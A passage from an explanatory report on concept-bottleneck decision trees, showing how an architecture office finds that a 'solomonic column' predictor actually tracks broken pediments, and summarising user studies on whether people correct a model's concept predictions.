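Three styles improve, as expected, but Baroque gets worse. The model must be using something other than columns to recognise some Baroque facades that lack them. The Baroque result could be an accident of a few photographs, and the check does not show what the predictor is responding to.

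The training annotations show that solomonic columns usually occur with broken pediments. The office therefore collects 200 more photographs, 50 for each combination of the two elements, and counts how often the model reports a column:

| | Broken pediment | No broken pediment |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonic column | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| No solomonic column | 46 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The model's answer about columns matches the presence of a column in 108 of the 200 photographs (54 percent) and the presence of a broken pediment in 188 (94 percent). To confirm that the answer depends mainly on the pediment, the office takes the 49 photographs that contain both elements and in which the model reported a column. Covering the columns changes the answer in 2 of them, and covering the pediment changes it in 41. Covering a patch of plain wall of the same size changes none, so the changes are not due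 to covering part of the photograph.

The node tests for broken pediments. It passed the second check because broken pediments and columns nearly always occurred together in the first test set. In that set, 384 facades get the right label and 384 have entirely correct answers on their paths, but the two groups differ. Ten Baroque facades get the right label even though the tree wrongly reports a column, and another ten get the wrong label even though all three answers on their paths are correct.

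Correcting the answers to the third question would make this tree less accurate. Thirteen of those answers are wrong, and correcting them would fix the tree's label for three facades but make it wrong for the other ten.

The office should retrain the column predictor on photographs where the two elements occur separately. It could also add a fourth question, about broken pediments, for facades without a column. If ten of the Baroque facades without columns and one Renaissance facade have broken pediments, the new tree would label 389 of the 400 facades (97 percent) correctly when given true answers. This is slightly better than before, and the questions on the path would match the evidence the tree uses.

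### How people use the concepts

A tree that passes every check can still be of little help if people do not look at its answers or correct them. The two studies by Bogani and colleagues mentioned in the first section are relevant evidence, although they did not use a tree. After exclusions, 363 people sorted the emails and 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. They were native English speakers from the UK and took part online. Each classified ten items with one of four levels of support. The model was right on eight of the ten, so copying its labels would give 80 percent accuracy.

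| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support were significantly better than none in the email study, but only the two that showed concepts were significantly better in the sparrow study. The three did not differ significantly from one another in overall accuracy in either study. The best results were only three points above copying the model.

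More than a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest mostly changed concepts that were wrong. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. Participants left two thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts uncorrected, although the researchers had chosen photographs in which every concept was clearly visible.

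Changing concepts was associated with better results for the sparrows but not for the emails. Participants were right on 88 percent of the sparrows for which they changed at least one concept and on 79 percent of the others. Leaving out the people who never changed anything raised the interactive group's accuracy to 86 percent, and its lead over the group that saw only labels was then just statistically significant. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that those who used the feature may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out the same kind of participant in the email study brought no similar gain. The results of the two studies may also differ because a striped chest is easier to judge than whether an email creates time pressure.

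The comparison with unaided participants is less reliable for the sparrows. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those who failed were unaided. If the exclusions removed the less careful people, they made the unaided group look better and the model's benefit look smaller.

Seeing concepts did not change participants' overall trust in the model. However, compared with participants who saw only labels, those who had changed at least one concept gave the model lower ratings on whether it could do better than a novice. This may be a reasonable response to finding its mistakes.

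These results may not carry over to trees. Participants saw all six concepts at once, whereas someone correcting a tree may have to answer a new question after each change. The surveys by Wan and colleagues, described earlier, used a tree but did not ask anyone to correct an answer. An organisation that plans to rely on corrections should therefore run a small trial with its own staff, including photographs the tree mislabels, and count how many wrong labels the staff correct and how many correct labels they change to wrong ones.
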